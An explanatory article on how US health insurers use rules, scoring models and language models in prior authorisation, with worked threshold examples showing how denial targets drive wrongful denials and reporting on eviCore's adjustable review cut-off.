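# Automated prior authorisation by health insurers: savings and wrongful denials

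## How prior authorisation works and where trained models enter it

Prior authorisation is a condition in a health insurance plan: the insurer pays for certain treatments only if it has approved them before the patient receives them. The practice is mostly American. Its usual targets, according to NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), are expensive drugs, MRI and CT scans, planned surgery, equipment such as wheelchairs, and the more intensive kinds of mental health care. (NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators.)

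Prior authorisation is one form of utilisation review, in which an insurer checks before, during or after care whether the patient needs it. Approval in advance suits things a doctor orders one at a time, like a drug or a scan. A hospital stay combines many services, and stopping to approve each one would disrupt care, so insurers tend to check those services after the bill arrives (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024, *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*).

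Insurers approve most requests. Software now does much of the sorting, and some of these programs are models trained on past cases rather than written as rules.

### One request, from order to appeal

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. Someone in the practice has to find out whether the patient's plan requires approval for the scan, which is a chore because the lists of services that need approval differ between plans. If the plan does require it, the office fills in the insurer's form. Brot and colleagues describe forms for drugs that consist largely of yes-or-no questions about why this product was chosen, what the patient has already tried, and what records support the answers. A form for a back scan might ask how long the pain has lasted and whether the patient has had physiotherapy.

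The office sends the form and some records by web portal, fax or phone. Insurers do not have direct access to the patient's full record, so they work from summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). A request can therefore fail because of a missing page, even when the patient plainly qualifies.

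The insurer, or a review company it hires to decide requests, first checks whether the plan still covers the patient, whether it covers the service, and whether the doctor is in the plan's network. A refusal based on these clerical checks is an administrative denial. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress by the commission that advises it on Medicaid, distinguishes these denials from those in which the insurer finds that the care does not meet its medical necessity criteria.

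The insurer compares the request with a coverage guideline, the plan's written standard for the service. Care that meets the standard is "medically necessary" in the insurance sense. Many plans first run an automatic check, and if the answers from the doctor's office match the guideline, the office may get approval within a minute. Otherwise the file goes to a nurse, or to a pharmacist if the request is for a drug. The nurse can typically approve the request or ask for more records, and passes doubtful cases to a physician. The physician can approve the request, approve less than the doctor asked for (a partial denial), or deny it.

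The treating doctor can often argue the case with the reviewer by phone. Doctors complain to regulators that the reviewer may come from another specialty or may not be a physician. If the denial stands, the insurer sends a letter with its reasons, and the patient or doctor can appeal, usually to the insurer first and then to an outside reviewer, but few do. A federal rule taking effect in 2026 and 2027 cuts the time Medicaid managed care plans have for an ordinary decision from fourteen days to seven, which gives them one more reason to automate.

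### Why insurers do this

An insured patient pays only part of the price of a treatment, or none, and the doctor who orders it pays nothing, so neither has much reason to turn down care that helps a little and costs a lot. Economists call this moral hazard. Some of the resulting care is low-value, meaning its expected benefit to the patient is small or nil compared with its cost and risks.

In *Reimagining Prior Authorization*, Gratias (2022), writing on behalf of the review company eviCore, uses routine PET/CT scans to argue for prior authorisation. Specialist societies advise against using these scans to monitor patients who have no symptoms, but in a survey that Gratias cites, 39% of physicians did so for more than half of their patients. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, also argues for prior authorisation on safety grounds, since unneeded treatment can injure people.

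Brot and colleagues set out the economics in a small model of a drug. Let *V* be what the drug is worth to a patient over and above the next best option, and *C* its extra cost. A fully insured patient takes the drug whenever *V* is above zero, so the waste lies among patients for whom *V* is positive but smaller than *C*. Prior authorisation adds an amount of paperwork, *a*, for each patient who still gets the drug. Written as a sum over patients, the change in social welfare is

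$$\Delta W = \sum_{\text{patients who lose the drug}} (C_i - V_i) \;-\; a \times (\text{number who still get it})$$

Whether prior authorisation produces a net gain for society depends on how much the patients who go without a drug would have benefited from it. In a hypothetical example, a drug costs $1,000 more than the alternative. Prior authorisation stops 10 patients from getting it, while 90 still do, at $30 of paperwork each. If the drug was worth $300 to eight of the ten and $2,000 to the other two, society saves $10,000, loses $6,400 of benefit and spends $2,700 on paperwork, for a net gain of $900. If the drug was worth $2,000 to three of the ten instead of two, the gain becomes a loss of $800, although the insurer's drug bill still falls by $10,000.

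The paperwork itself may help sort requests, because the form gives the insurer information about the patient and a doctor's willingness to fill it in signals that the doctor thinks the drug matters. Brot and colleagues call this an "informative ordeal". It sorts badly if doctors give more weight to their own time than to the patient's benefit. Brot and colleagues also note that insurers may have less public-spirited reasons to restrict a drug, such as discouraging the costly patients who take it from enrolling, or earning a rebate from the manufacturer of a competing drug.

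How strongly an insurer feels the pull to refuse depends on who keeps averted spending, the money that a payer does not spend because care was refused or not given. US coverage comes in several forms:

- Many people have a plan through an employer. In an insured plan the insurer collects premiums and bears the cost of care. In a self-funded plan the employer bears the cost and hires an insurer to administer it.
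- People without such a plan can buy one on the individual market, where the insurer again bears the cost.
- Medicaid, which states run with federal money for people on low incomes, either pays doctors and hospitals directly ("fee for service") or pays private managed care plans a set amount per member.
- Medicare covers people aged 65 and over or with disabilities. In traditional Medicare the government is the insurer, and until 2026 it seldom required prior authorisation. In Medicare Advantage the government pays private plans to provide the coverage. Private plans also run Medicare's drug benefit, Part D.

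A private plan with a fixed income per member keeps what it does not spend, at least until premiums or government payments adjust. It records *C* in its accounts. *V* goes to the patient, and losing it affects the plan only indirectly, through appeals, departing customers or later illness that the plan has to pay for.

### The jobs that software does

The oldest tools follow fixed rules and are not trained on data. A programmer turns the guideline into if-then statements, such as "if the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy and still has pain, approve the scan." All the states and managed care plans that MACPAC interviewed used some automation, most often this kind. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they can still contain errors. One patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding mistake in a state's algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people.

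A scoring model estimates the chance that a reviewer would approve a new request. Developers fit it to past requests, each recorded with the diagnosis, treatment, patient details and the insurer's decision. The insurer picks a threshold, immediately approves requests that score above it and sends the rest to staff. The model learns to predict the insurer's past decisions rather than whether patients needed the care. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that such a model can entrench earlier wrongful denials and that its training data may predate changes in coverage policy.

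Other models predict how much care a patient will need, such as how many days in a rehabilitation centre after a hip fracture. Developers can train them on earlier patients' records and lengths of stay. The output describes what happened to similar people, and one patient may differ from them for reasons not in the data. For example, according to Stanford Health Policy, tools used to judge when someone can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have information on who is at home to help.

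Language models, the newest type, process free text. They extract facts from doctors' notes and compare them with the guideline, summarise a file for the reviewer, or draft the letter that explains a denial. Developers first train them on very large amounts of general text, and a vendor may then train them further on medical documents.

Cohere Health sells prior authorisation software to health plans. In Medical Economics' *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026), Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, described the company's document-reading models, which clinicians train to find the relevant facts in a record. If a required MRI result is missing, the software prompts the doctor's office for it during submission. Covino said such prompts had cut missing-information problems by 30% to 40%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but the mechanism is plausible because incomplete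 files cause many denials unrelated to the patient's condition.

Doctors' offices also use language models, to fill in forms and write appeals. A single request may pass through several tools, with a language model extracting the facts, fixed rules checking them and a scoring model routing the file to its next reviewer.

### How many insurers use trained models

The most detailed counts come from NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Sixteen states used their legal powers to question 93 large insurers, with answers due in January 2025. Of these, 78 (84%) used AI for something, which includes marketing and fraud detection. The answers on prior authorisation from the 76 insurers that sell individual plans are more to the point:

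| Task for the model | Using, planning or exploring | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a service needs approval | 26 | 7 |
| Review requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Review requests for denial | 9 | 4 |

Other published percentages from the same survey measure different things. Mello and colleagues report that 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorisation. That appears to count 18 insurers with a system in production and 16 that planned one within a year, because 34 out of 93 is 37%, and the same calculation reproduces their figures for two other activities. The regulators' summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 29%, apparently by dividing the same 18 by the 62 answers that named any stage. Neither percentage fits well with the 29 insurers that reported approval models in production for individual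 plans alone. Between a fifth and two-fifths of large insurers probably had a trained model at work on prior authorisation at the start of 2025.

The survey left out Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and self-funded employer plans. NAIC's definition of AI excluded fixed rules but included ordinary statistical regression, whereas MACPAC counted both rules and models as automation, so their findings are not directly comparable. The numbers are also almost two years old. Insurers have since promised faster approvals, telling state regulators that the share of complete requests approved within minutes should rise from about 20% to 80% in 2027, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*.

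Insurers often say that AI approves requests and never denies them. Covino called this "non-negotiable", and the states and plans that let software make decisions told MACPAC much the same, except for one state whose system issues administrative denials. The four insurers that use models to review requests for denial are a small exception, and even at those insurers a person may sign the refusal.

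But this assurance is limited, because software still selects which requests staff review. If it approves 85% on the spot, staff can refuse only the other 15%. Reviewers may then work from a summary written by another model, which Mello and colleagues fear will give them a preconceived idea of the right answer. Norman and Tahir report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that executives of nearly every major insurer told Wall Street analysts in 2026 that using AI in coverage decisions would save money. Insurers would save by paying fewer people to approve routine scans, but also by refusing more care.

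### Right and wrong decisions

Every decided request has one of four outcomes:

| | The request met the coverage rules | The request did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer approves** | Right approval | Wrongful approval: the plan pays for care that it did not owe |
| **Insurer denies** | Wrongful denial: the patient loses or waits for care that the plan owed | Right denial |

Wrongful approvals and wrongful denials are both hard to identify in an insurer's database. Nobody complains about a wrongful approval. A patient can appeal a wrongful denial, but if the patient gives up, it looks the same in the database as a correct one. A developer who trains a scoring model on those records therefore has no label showing which decisions were wrong.

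The table also depends on what "wrong" means. An auditor considers a denial wrong if the request met the plan's coverage rules, which is what "wrongful denial" means when unqualified. For an economist, it is wrong if the care was worth more than it cost (*V* > *C*).

The two tests can give different results. Some plans pay for an expensive drug only after a cheaper one has failed. If a doctor has good grounds to expect the cheaper drug to fail, refusing the expensive one follows the rules, but the harm to the patient may outweigh the savings. A scan can also meet every criterion in the guideline yet have no prospect of changing the treatment, in which case denying it breaks the rules without depriving the patient of anything of medical value.

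When setting coverage rules, insurers consider whether a service is the most cost-effective option as well as whether research supports it, but they account for cost unevenly. NAIC notes that definitions of medical necessity differ between insurers, and MACPAC notes that federal Medicaid law and regulations do not define the term. Denying the same request for the same patient could therefore be correct at one insurer and wrongful at another.

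A doctor who knows that a scan needs approval may not request it, either to spare the office the paperwork or because a refusal seems likely. This is a deterred request, and the industry calls the phenomenon the sentinel effect. Insurers count it as a benefit. In work for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, cited by NAIC, the actuarial firm Milliman found that prior authorisation encourages doctors to improve because they know that someone is checking them against clinical criteria.

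Requests that prior authorisation deters doctors from making do not appear in any denial rate, so a plan could refuse almost nothing and still sharply cut the use of a service. Whether that is good depends on which requests doctors drop. They may skip a pointless scan or switch a patient to a cheaper drug that works as well, but they may also give up on care that the patient needed and the plan would have covered. The patient then has no denial to appeal.

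## How moving a model's threshold sets the denial rate

Estimating a request's chance of approval is separate from deciding what to do with that estimate, so a developer can change the decision without retraining the model. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains this distinction. The library sets the threshold at a probability of 0.5 by default, which the guide warns is a poor choice for most uses. In one of the guide's examples, tuning the threshold to an insurance company's own measure of value put it near 0.02 without changing the model or its probabilities.

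An insurer can therefore double its denials overnight by moving the threshold, without making the model any better or worse. The share of denials that are wrongful does change, and an invented example shows by how much.

### An invented example

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests, of which 90,000 meet the coverage rules ("necessary") and 10,000 do not ("unnecessary"). A model gives each request a suspicion score, which is higher the more the request resembles past unnecessary ones. (This is the previous section's approval score reversed.) The scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for necessary requests and one centred on 1.5 for unnecessary requests, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is useful, because given one request of each kind, it scores the unnecessary one higher 86% of the time. But the curves overlap, so some necessary requests score higher than some unnecessary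 ones.

If the insurer denies every request that scores above a threshold *t*, its denial rate is

$$0.9\,[1-\Phi(t)] + 0.1\,[1-\Phi(t-1.5)]$$

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. An insurer with a target denial rate sets this expression equal to the target and solves for *t*. Three targets give these results, with counts rounded to the nearest ten:

| Target denial rate | Threshold | Right denials | Wrongful denials | Wrongful share of denials | Wrongful approvals |
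|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.02 | 3,030 | 1,970 | 39% | 6,970 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 4,730 | 5,270 | 53% | 5,270 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 6,740 | 13,260 | 66% | 3,260 |

At the 10% target, more than half of the denials are wrongful, even though exactly 10% of the requests are unnecessary. There are nine necessary requests for every unnecessary one, so denying a small share of the necessary requests produces more denials than denying a much larger share of the unnecessary ones.

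The wrongful share of all denials also understates the wrongful share of the denials added when the insurer tightens the threshold. Raising the target denial rate from 5% to 10% adds 5,000 denials, of which about 3,300 (66%) are wrongful. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds 10,000, of which about 7,990 (80%) are wrongful. The share rises because the model denies the most suspicious requests first, so each further step denies requests that look more like legitimate ones. Someone who audits a random sample of denials at the 10% target will find 53% of them wrongful and may assume the same share for the denials added by the last tightening, when it was about 66%.

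A better model, with the two curves 3 apart instead of 1.5, would reduce wrongful denials at the 10% target from 5,270 to about 1,750. At the 20% target, at least half of the 20,000 denials must be wrongful even if the model ranks every request perfectly, because only 10,000 requests are unnecessary.

With a fixed denial target, the share of denials that are wrongful also rises when doctors submit fewer unnecessary requests. If doctors drop half of their unnecessary requests and the unnecessary share falls to 5%, an insurer that still wants to deny 10% of requests has to lower its threshold. With the original model, about 73% of its denials are then wrongful.

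These figures rest on assumptions about the share of unnecessary requests, the shape of the curves and the gap between them, so they are not estimates of what real insurers do. The targets are in a realistic range, since Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 7.7% of nearly 53 million requests in 2024, according to AcademyHealth (2026).

### When the model only chooses what people review

Where the model only selects files for review and a person makes every refusal, the denial rate has two factors:

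$$\text{denial rate} = \text{share sent to review} \times \text{share of reviewed requests denied}$$

The model's threshold controls the first factor. ProPublica reported that the algorithm at eviCore, a review company, cannot deny a request, but former employees said the company could move the algorithm's threshold.

Suppose the example also includes human reviewers, who deny 60% of the unnecessary requests that reach them and 15% of the necessary ones, perhaps because a page is missing from the file. These rates stay fixed, and only the threshold for review changes.

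| Sent to review | Share of reviewed requests denied | Overall denial rate | Wrongful denials | Wrongful share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 3.6% | 790 | 22% |
| 20% | 30% | 6.0% | 1,990 | 33% |
| 40% | 25% | 9.9% | 4,700 | 47% |

The overall denial rate nearly triples and wrongful denials rise sixfold, even though the model denies nothing itself and no reviewer has become stricter. The reviewers even seem more lenient, because they deny a smaller share of the requests they see. A regulator who checked only that a clinician signed each denial, or who tracked only the reviewers' own denial rates, would miss the increase.

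At a denial rate of about 10%, human review reduces wrongful denials from 5,270 with the model alone to 4,700, because reviewers find things in the file that the model's score did not capture. This improvement depends on reviewers judging each file afresh. If they treat a high score as a reason to refuse, they add less information and deny more requests.

### The threshold that would serve society

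*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the usual machine learning approach, which an insurer could use to decide how many requests to deny. The insurer would attach a cost to each kind of error and choose the action with the lowest expected cost, given the model's probabilities.

Let *p* be the chance that the care is unnecessary, *s* its cost, and *b* its benefit to the patient if it is necessary. Assume that unnecessary care is worth nothing. Denying the request saves *s* for certain and loses *b* with probability 1 − *p*. Society gains from the denial when

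$$(1-p)\,b < s, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > 1-\frac{s}{b}$$

If the care costs $3,000 and is worth $15,000 to a patient who needs it, the cut-off is 1 − 3,000/15,000 = 0.8. The insurer should refuse only when it is at least 80% sure that the care is unnecessary. A request with an even chance of being unnecessary has an expected benefit of $7,500, well above the $3,000 cost.

Applying this to the example means converting suspicion scores into probabilities. For a score *x*, Bayes' rule gives

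$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + 9\,e^{\,1.125-1.5x}}$$

where the 9 is the ratio of necessary to unnecessary requests. At the threshold for the 5% target, *p* is only 0.43. For the 10% and 20% targets it is 0.27 and 0.15. To reach 0.8 the threshold must rise to 3.14, and at that level the insurer denies about 580 requests, or 0.6%, of which some 76 are wrongful. In money, with the insurer's position added for use below:

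| Denial rate | Averted spending | Benefit lost by patients | Net for society | Net for an insurer that bears a tenth of the lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $1.7m | $1.1m | +$0.6m | +$1.6m |
| 5% | $15.0m | $29.6m | −$14.6m | +$12.0m |
| 10% | $30.0m | $79.0m | −$49.0m | +$22.1m |
| 20% | $60.0m | $198.9m | −$138.9m | +$40.1m |

The answer is sensitive to *b*. If necessary care is worth $5,000 instead of $15,000, because the patient has a decent alternative, the cut-off falls to 0.4. The 5% target now gains society about $5.1 million, and the 10% target about $3.7 million. An evaluator who compared the 10% policy only with no denials would call it a success, and would have to compare it with the 5% policy to see that the extra denials lost about $1.5 million.

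Refusing every request that is more likely than not to be unnecessary, a cut-off of 0.5, loses society about $7.3 million with *b* back at $15,000. This rule is flawed because a scan can be worth doing even when the chance of finding a deadly condition is far below one half. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who has chest discomfort. A model gives a 52% chance that the cause is acid reflux and a 30% chance that it is one of three dangerous conditions, such as a tear in the aorta. An insurer that pays for a scan only if a dangerous cause is more likely than not would refuse this patient, who on the paper's illustrative death rates has a 5.6% chance of dying or having a cardiac arrest within 30 days.

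No single cut-off suits every service, for the same reason. With *s* at $3,000, the cut-off is 0.8 when necessary care is worth $15,000 and 0.99 when it is worth $300,000. An insurer that applies one cut-off to wheelchairs, back scans and cancer drugs is too strict for some services, too lax for others, or both.

Better information does more good than a better threshold. If one of the human reviewers described earlier refuses a request that the model rated at *p* = 0.5, the chance that the request is unnecessary rises to 0.8, just enough to justify the denial. The best policy for society is therefore to send reviewers only requests rated above 0.5, about 3,580 of the 100,000. They would deny about 1,600, 180 of them wrongly, for a net gain of $2.1 million before the cost of their time, compared with at most $0.6 million for the model alone.

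The analysis so far treats requests as fixed, but doctors may adapt to the threshold. In *A Theory of Utilization Review*, Dranove and Spier model doctors who choose what to recommend knowing that the insurer will check. If doctors have strong incentives to overtreat, review raises welfare by removing unnecessary care. It can also help when doctors have incentives to undertreat, because the insurer filters out the least valuable cases, which encourages doctors to recommend more treatment. How well review works depends on the insurer committing to its approval threshold in advance, and the best threshold may look too strict when someone later examines a single refused patient.

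That is a serious argument for tolerating some denials that the rule above would forbid, but it applies only to a fixed threshold. Doctors have nothing definite to adapt to if an insurer keeps its threshold secret and moves it when spending runs high.

### The threshold that pays the insurer

The insurer saves *s* like society does but bears only a share of the lost benefit, λ (lambda). Its own rule is to deny when

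$$(1-p)\,\lambda b < s$$

With λ at one tenth and the same prices as before, the left side can never exceed $1,500, and the right side is $3,000. The insurer therefore gains from every denial, including denials of requests it knows are necessary, so the last column of the table keeps rising while society's losses grow. The insurer has a reason to approve a request only if λ exceeds *s*/*b*, which is one fifth here. At λ = 0.5 its cut-off would be 0.6, still below society's 0.8.

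The figure of one tenth is invented, but there is evidence that insurers respond to the share they bear. Some Medicare drug plans pay only for drugs, while others also pay the patient's hospital and doctors' bills. Starc and Town (2020), in *Externalities and Benefit Design in Health Insurance*, found that the second kind cover drugs more generously, and that the difference comes from drugs that reduce other medical spending or treat chronic conditions. According to a summary of the work in The Incidental Economist's *Upshot extra*, drug-only plans would spend 13% more on drugs if they took account of the medical savings, and their failure to do so costs traditional Medicare $475 million a year. Patients also bear pain and inconvenience, which neither kind of plan has to pay for.

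Real insurers do not deny everything, so something restrains them. Appeals are one candidate. Suppose that each denial costs *k* to issue, that patients or doctors overturn a share *a* of wrongful denials, and that each overturned denial costs the insurer *h* in handling as well as the price of the care. Ignoring delay, the insurer's expected gain from a denial is

$$s - k - (1-p)\,\big[\,a(s+h) + (1-a)\,\lambda b\,\big]$$

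If *k* is $100, *h* is $500 and *a* is 5%, the insurer still gains $1,300 by refusing a request that is certainly necessary (*p* = 0). Successful appeals would have to reverse 70% of wrongful denials to eliminate that gain.

Even when most appeals succeed, *a*, the share of wrongful denials overturned on appeal, can be small if few people appeal. AcademyHealth reports that 80.7% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials were overturned in 2024. If patients appealed one wrongful denial in twenty and won at that rate, *a* would be about 4%. Aetna's *IL 2024 Evicore Prior Authorization Statistics*, which cover requests that eviCore handled for the insurer in Illinois, list 1,486 denials out of 7,465 requests. Appeals upheld 20 of the denials and overturned 11. If at least a fifth of the denials were wrongful, appeals corrected less than 4% of the wrongful denials.

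For the insurer's rule to match society's in the example, each wrongful denial must cost it an extra $13,500 on average, the nine tenths of the benefit that it does not bear. Courts, regulators and damage to its reputation have to impose that cost. If only one wrongful denial in fifty comes to light, the penalty for that one would have to be $675,000. Customers who leave and doctors who quit the network impose part of the cost without a court, but they can react only to denials they hear about.

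The cost of review also limits how many files an insurer can afford to open. In the two-stage example, raising the share sent to review from 20% to 40% adds 20,000 files. Reviewing them at $50 each costs $1 million and averts about $11.6 million of spending. After counting its tenth of the lost benefit, the insurer gains as long as a review costs less than about $375. Society loses heavily, because about 70% of the added denials are wrongful. Software that reads and summarises files loosens this limit by making review cheaper. Cheaper review is good in itself, but it also makes it profitable to examine requests that the insurer would once have approved without review.

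### Paperwork as a screen

The example so far assumes that doctors send in every request, however much work the form takes. The theory of the "informative ordeal" helps to show when that work screens out the requests that should not be made.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, asked how a government can direct help to people who need it when it cannot observe need. One answer is an "ordeal", a burden that benefits nobody directly but that only some people will accept. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain 10. A procedure that takes 11 units from each applicant deters the second but still leaves the first with a gain of 89, so the government learns who needs help more without having to ask. The drawback is that the first applicant loses 11 units. The method works only if the burden,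 relative to what people would gain, is substantially greater for those it is meant to exclude.

*Strategic sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Kenya in which some households received chlorine solution for their water directly, while others got vouchers they had to walk to a market to redeem. The walk greatly reduced how much chlorine people took but barely reduced how much they used to treat water, because most of those who stayed home would not have used it.

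The best size for the burden depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Zeckhauser calculates it for a good that costs 10 to produce and sells to patients for 1. If a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 1%, the best burden is worth 8. If it cuts demand by only 0.2%, the best burden is worth 0.8, and if demand responds even less, it is zero. Price has little effect on demand for gall bladder removal, so a burden there would only waste effort.

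Prior authorisation paperwork doesn't fit the theory well, because the doctor's office does the work and the patient gets the benefit. If doctors weighed the patient's benefit as the patient would, a form that takes $30 of staff time would deter only requests worth less than $30. Brot and colleagues show that paperwork alone sorts patients efficiently when its cost equals the extra social cost of the drug. For a drug that costs $1,000 more than its alternative, that would mean $1,000 of paperwork for every patient who still gets it. A $30 form can deter requests worth more than $30 only if doctors give their own time more weight than the patient's benefit, and in that case paperwork sorts patients badly.

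Effort reveals need when everyone faces about the same burden. Zeckhauser points out that waiting times sort people badly when waiting is harder for some than for others, as it is for a very sick single parent with three young children. With forms, the burden varies between doctors' offices. A large hospital group has staff who do nothing else and know what each insurer looks for, while a solo doctor fills in the same form in the evening. Humpherys and Jones give an extreme example of how much skill at filling in forms can matter. If the office codes only the two harmless explanations for the chest discomfort, and the insurer's software rescales those to 100%, the same patient's calculated risk drops from 5.6% to 0.1%. If the office codes only the dangerous explanations, the calculated risk rises to about 18%.

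Gandhi and Shi (2025), in *Screening Through Soft Spending Limits*, separated the two ways a documentation rule can sort patients. In 2006 Medicare put an annual limit of $1,740 per patient on physical therapy. Therapists could exceed it by adding a billing code to attest that they had documented medical need, and Medicare then paid or refused. To measure need, Gandhi and Shi used machine learning on earlier claims to predict how much therapy each patient would have received before the limit existed. This assumes that patients who used to get more therapy needed more, but using age instead led to similar findings.

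Medicare's denial rate for patients who tried to go past the limit rose from 1% to 23%, and it rose most for those with the lowest predicted need. The share of patients who stopped just short of the limit also rose, from 18% to 26%, but by about the same amount at every level of need, so the paperwork discouraged useful and useless care alike.

The judging was also biased against patients of small providers, who were 55% more likely to be denied than patients of large providers with the same predicted need, a gap of 12.7 percentage points. Large providers supplied the supporting documentation more often, apparently because they had handled more cases and learned faster. Patients who were not white or had low incomes were 20% to 38% more likely to be denied than otherwise similar patients, mostly because they tended to see small providers. The limit on physical therapy in 2006 was unusual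 because it started after about eleven weeks of care, but the mechanism is not specific to therapy.

Language models may now weaken whatever evidence of a patient's need a doctor's effort provided, because a good letter can take only a minute to write. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested several models on writing the letters that accompany requests. The clinical content was strong throughout, but the models differed in how well they anticipated an insurer's objections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so almost perfectly, while GPT-4o earned full credit in only half of 16 scenarios in which the insurer required patients to try a cheaper drug first. Both models are now old. Small practices that use such tools could catch up with large ones, which would remove some of the unfairness that Gandhi and Shi found. Insurers would also receive more requests and find it harder to distinguish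 them by how well they are written.

In *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, Sun, Alpert and Jeon note that software is starting to automate both the requests and the decisions, which puts the value of checking every request in doubt. They are studying whether audits of individual providers could replace some of those checks.

### What an insurer would have to measure

The rule for society requires three quantities, but an insurer's database contains only *s*, the price of the care, in usable form. Even *s* needs adjusting for whatever the patient receives instead.

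The probability *p* must be the chance that the requested care is unnecessary. Past decisions can't be used to estimate it, because they include wrongful denials. Instead, the insurer can have independent clinicians judge a random sample of approved and denied requests, using the full medical record but without seeing the model's score or the original decision. It can then check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the requests the model rates at 80% are for unnecessary care.

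Calibration does not carry over from one population to another. In a hypothetical breast-imaging case, Humpherys and Jones take a model developed where 10% of images fall into the more suspicious of two categories and move it to a clinic where 40% do. An image that the model rated 30% likely to be in that category should now get 72%. A vendor that sells one model to many plans faces this problem with each new customer. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless, as it would be if it gave every request in the example a score of 10%.

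The benefit *b* is the hardest to estimate. It requires following patients after a denial to estimate, for each service, what they lose when they go without, wait, or take a substitute. An insurer that cannot estimate *b* can instead calculate how large it would have to be for the policy to do harm. In the example, raising the denial rate from 5% to 10% is a net loss to society if necessary care is worth more than about $4,550 on average.

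That calculation requires the wrongful share among the added denials, so auditors should sample those denials. If the insurer records the score and the threshold in force for each request, auditors can identify the cases that the latest tightening turned from approvals into denials. Reviewing a random 400 of these would estimate the wrongful share to within about five percentage points. In a two-stage system, auditors should sample from the denied requests that the new threshold added to the review queue. Humpherys and Jones would also have the insurer set its threshold in advance, so that an auditor can check the decision against it.

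Deterred requests leave no file to sample. Estimating them takes a comparison between similar patients whose doctors did and did not face the requirement.

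## What company and court documents show about three systems

Insurers do not publish the thresholds they use or the targets they set for staff. A few have become known through leaked files, public-records requests, lawsuits and a Senate investigation, and most of this material concerns three systems. EviCore's algorithm sorts requests before patients receive care, Cigna's PxDx checks bills afterwards, and NaviHealth's nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility.

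The evidence varies in reliability. An internal slide shows what managers told one another, and a signed court declaration is more reliable because the signer risks a perjury charge if it is false. Former employees know how a system worked, but nobody can cross-examine them if they are anonymous. A lawsuit's complaint is an accusation, and the insurer's formal answer may add little, because lawyers often deny a whole paragraph without explaining which part is untrue.

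### EviCore's movable cut-off

More than 100 insurers hire eviCore to decide prior authorisation requests, and their plans cover about 100 million people, or one in three insured Americans. Cigna has owned eviCore since 2018, but the company also works for Cigna's competitors. It reviews requests for expensive, specialised care such as scans, heart tests and cancer treatment. Most of what the public knows about its methods comes from an investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, which used internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews. Almost all the interviewees insisted on anonymity.

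The algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. Five former employees said that eviCore could change how many requests went on to its nurses and doctors. If it wanted more denials, it could send them every request that scored below 95%. If it wanted fewer, it could send only those below 75%. Some insiders called this "the dial". A request that scored 85% would be approved immediately with the threshold at 75%, but would go to a reviewer with the threshold at 95%. Total denials can therefore rise without any reviewer becoming stricter, because reviewers see more requests. The former employees gave the two percentages as examples, not as the settings for a particular client.

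A former employee who worked with the data said that Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which send more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly answer ProPublica's question about this, and Cigna did not respond. A former sales executive said insurers never explicitly asked for more denials but did ask about "controlling the spend". According to several former employees, EviCore also tightened the setting without telling clients when its savings looked too small to justify the contract. It loosened the setting when doctors or employers complained and the insurer asked it to.

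If these accounts are right, eviCore set its threshold to meet a savings goal, which effectively made it a target denial rate. Dranove and Spier's defence of strict review depends on a fixed threshold, but eviCore's changed with contract renewals and complaints.

EviCore sells its services under two kinds of contract. In the first, the insurer pays a flat fee for reviewing requests, so eviCore gains from denials only indirectly, by keeping the client happy. In the second, a risk contract, eviCore takes responsibility for paying the claims. ProPublica gives the example of an insurer that spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. If eviCore gets the cost down to $9 million, it keeps the other million or splits it with the insurer. A former executive said margins on these contracts were far higher.

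A risk contract gives eviCore a stronger reason to refuse than the insurer has. An insurer that refuses a scan may later have to pay to treat a disease that the scan would have caught, but a review company responsible only for the cost of scans would not. Its λ, defined in the last section as the share of the patient's lost benefit that it bears, is close to zero, and only appeals, regulators and its reputation deter it from refusing more.

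Cigna, replying for eviCore, said the teams that develop the algorithms and negotiate contracts "operate separately" from the reviewers. That separation keeps reviewers from knowing what a contract requires, but it does not address the dial, which determines what reaches them. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the amount of manual review did not appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that tie payment to cutting claims, because the law requires an objective evaluation.

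In its marketing, eviCore promises insurers a 3-to-1 return, meaning that they spend three dollars less on medical care and other costs for every dollar they pay eviCore. Its salespeople have also boasted of a 15% increase in denials. The promised return is plausible for a company that refuses expensive procedures, but it measures only the insurer's savings, so refusing a useless scan adds as much to it as refusing one that would have found a tumour.

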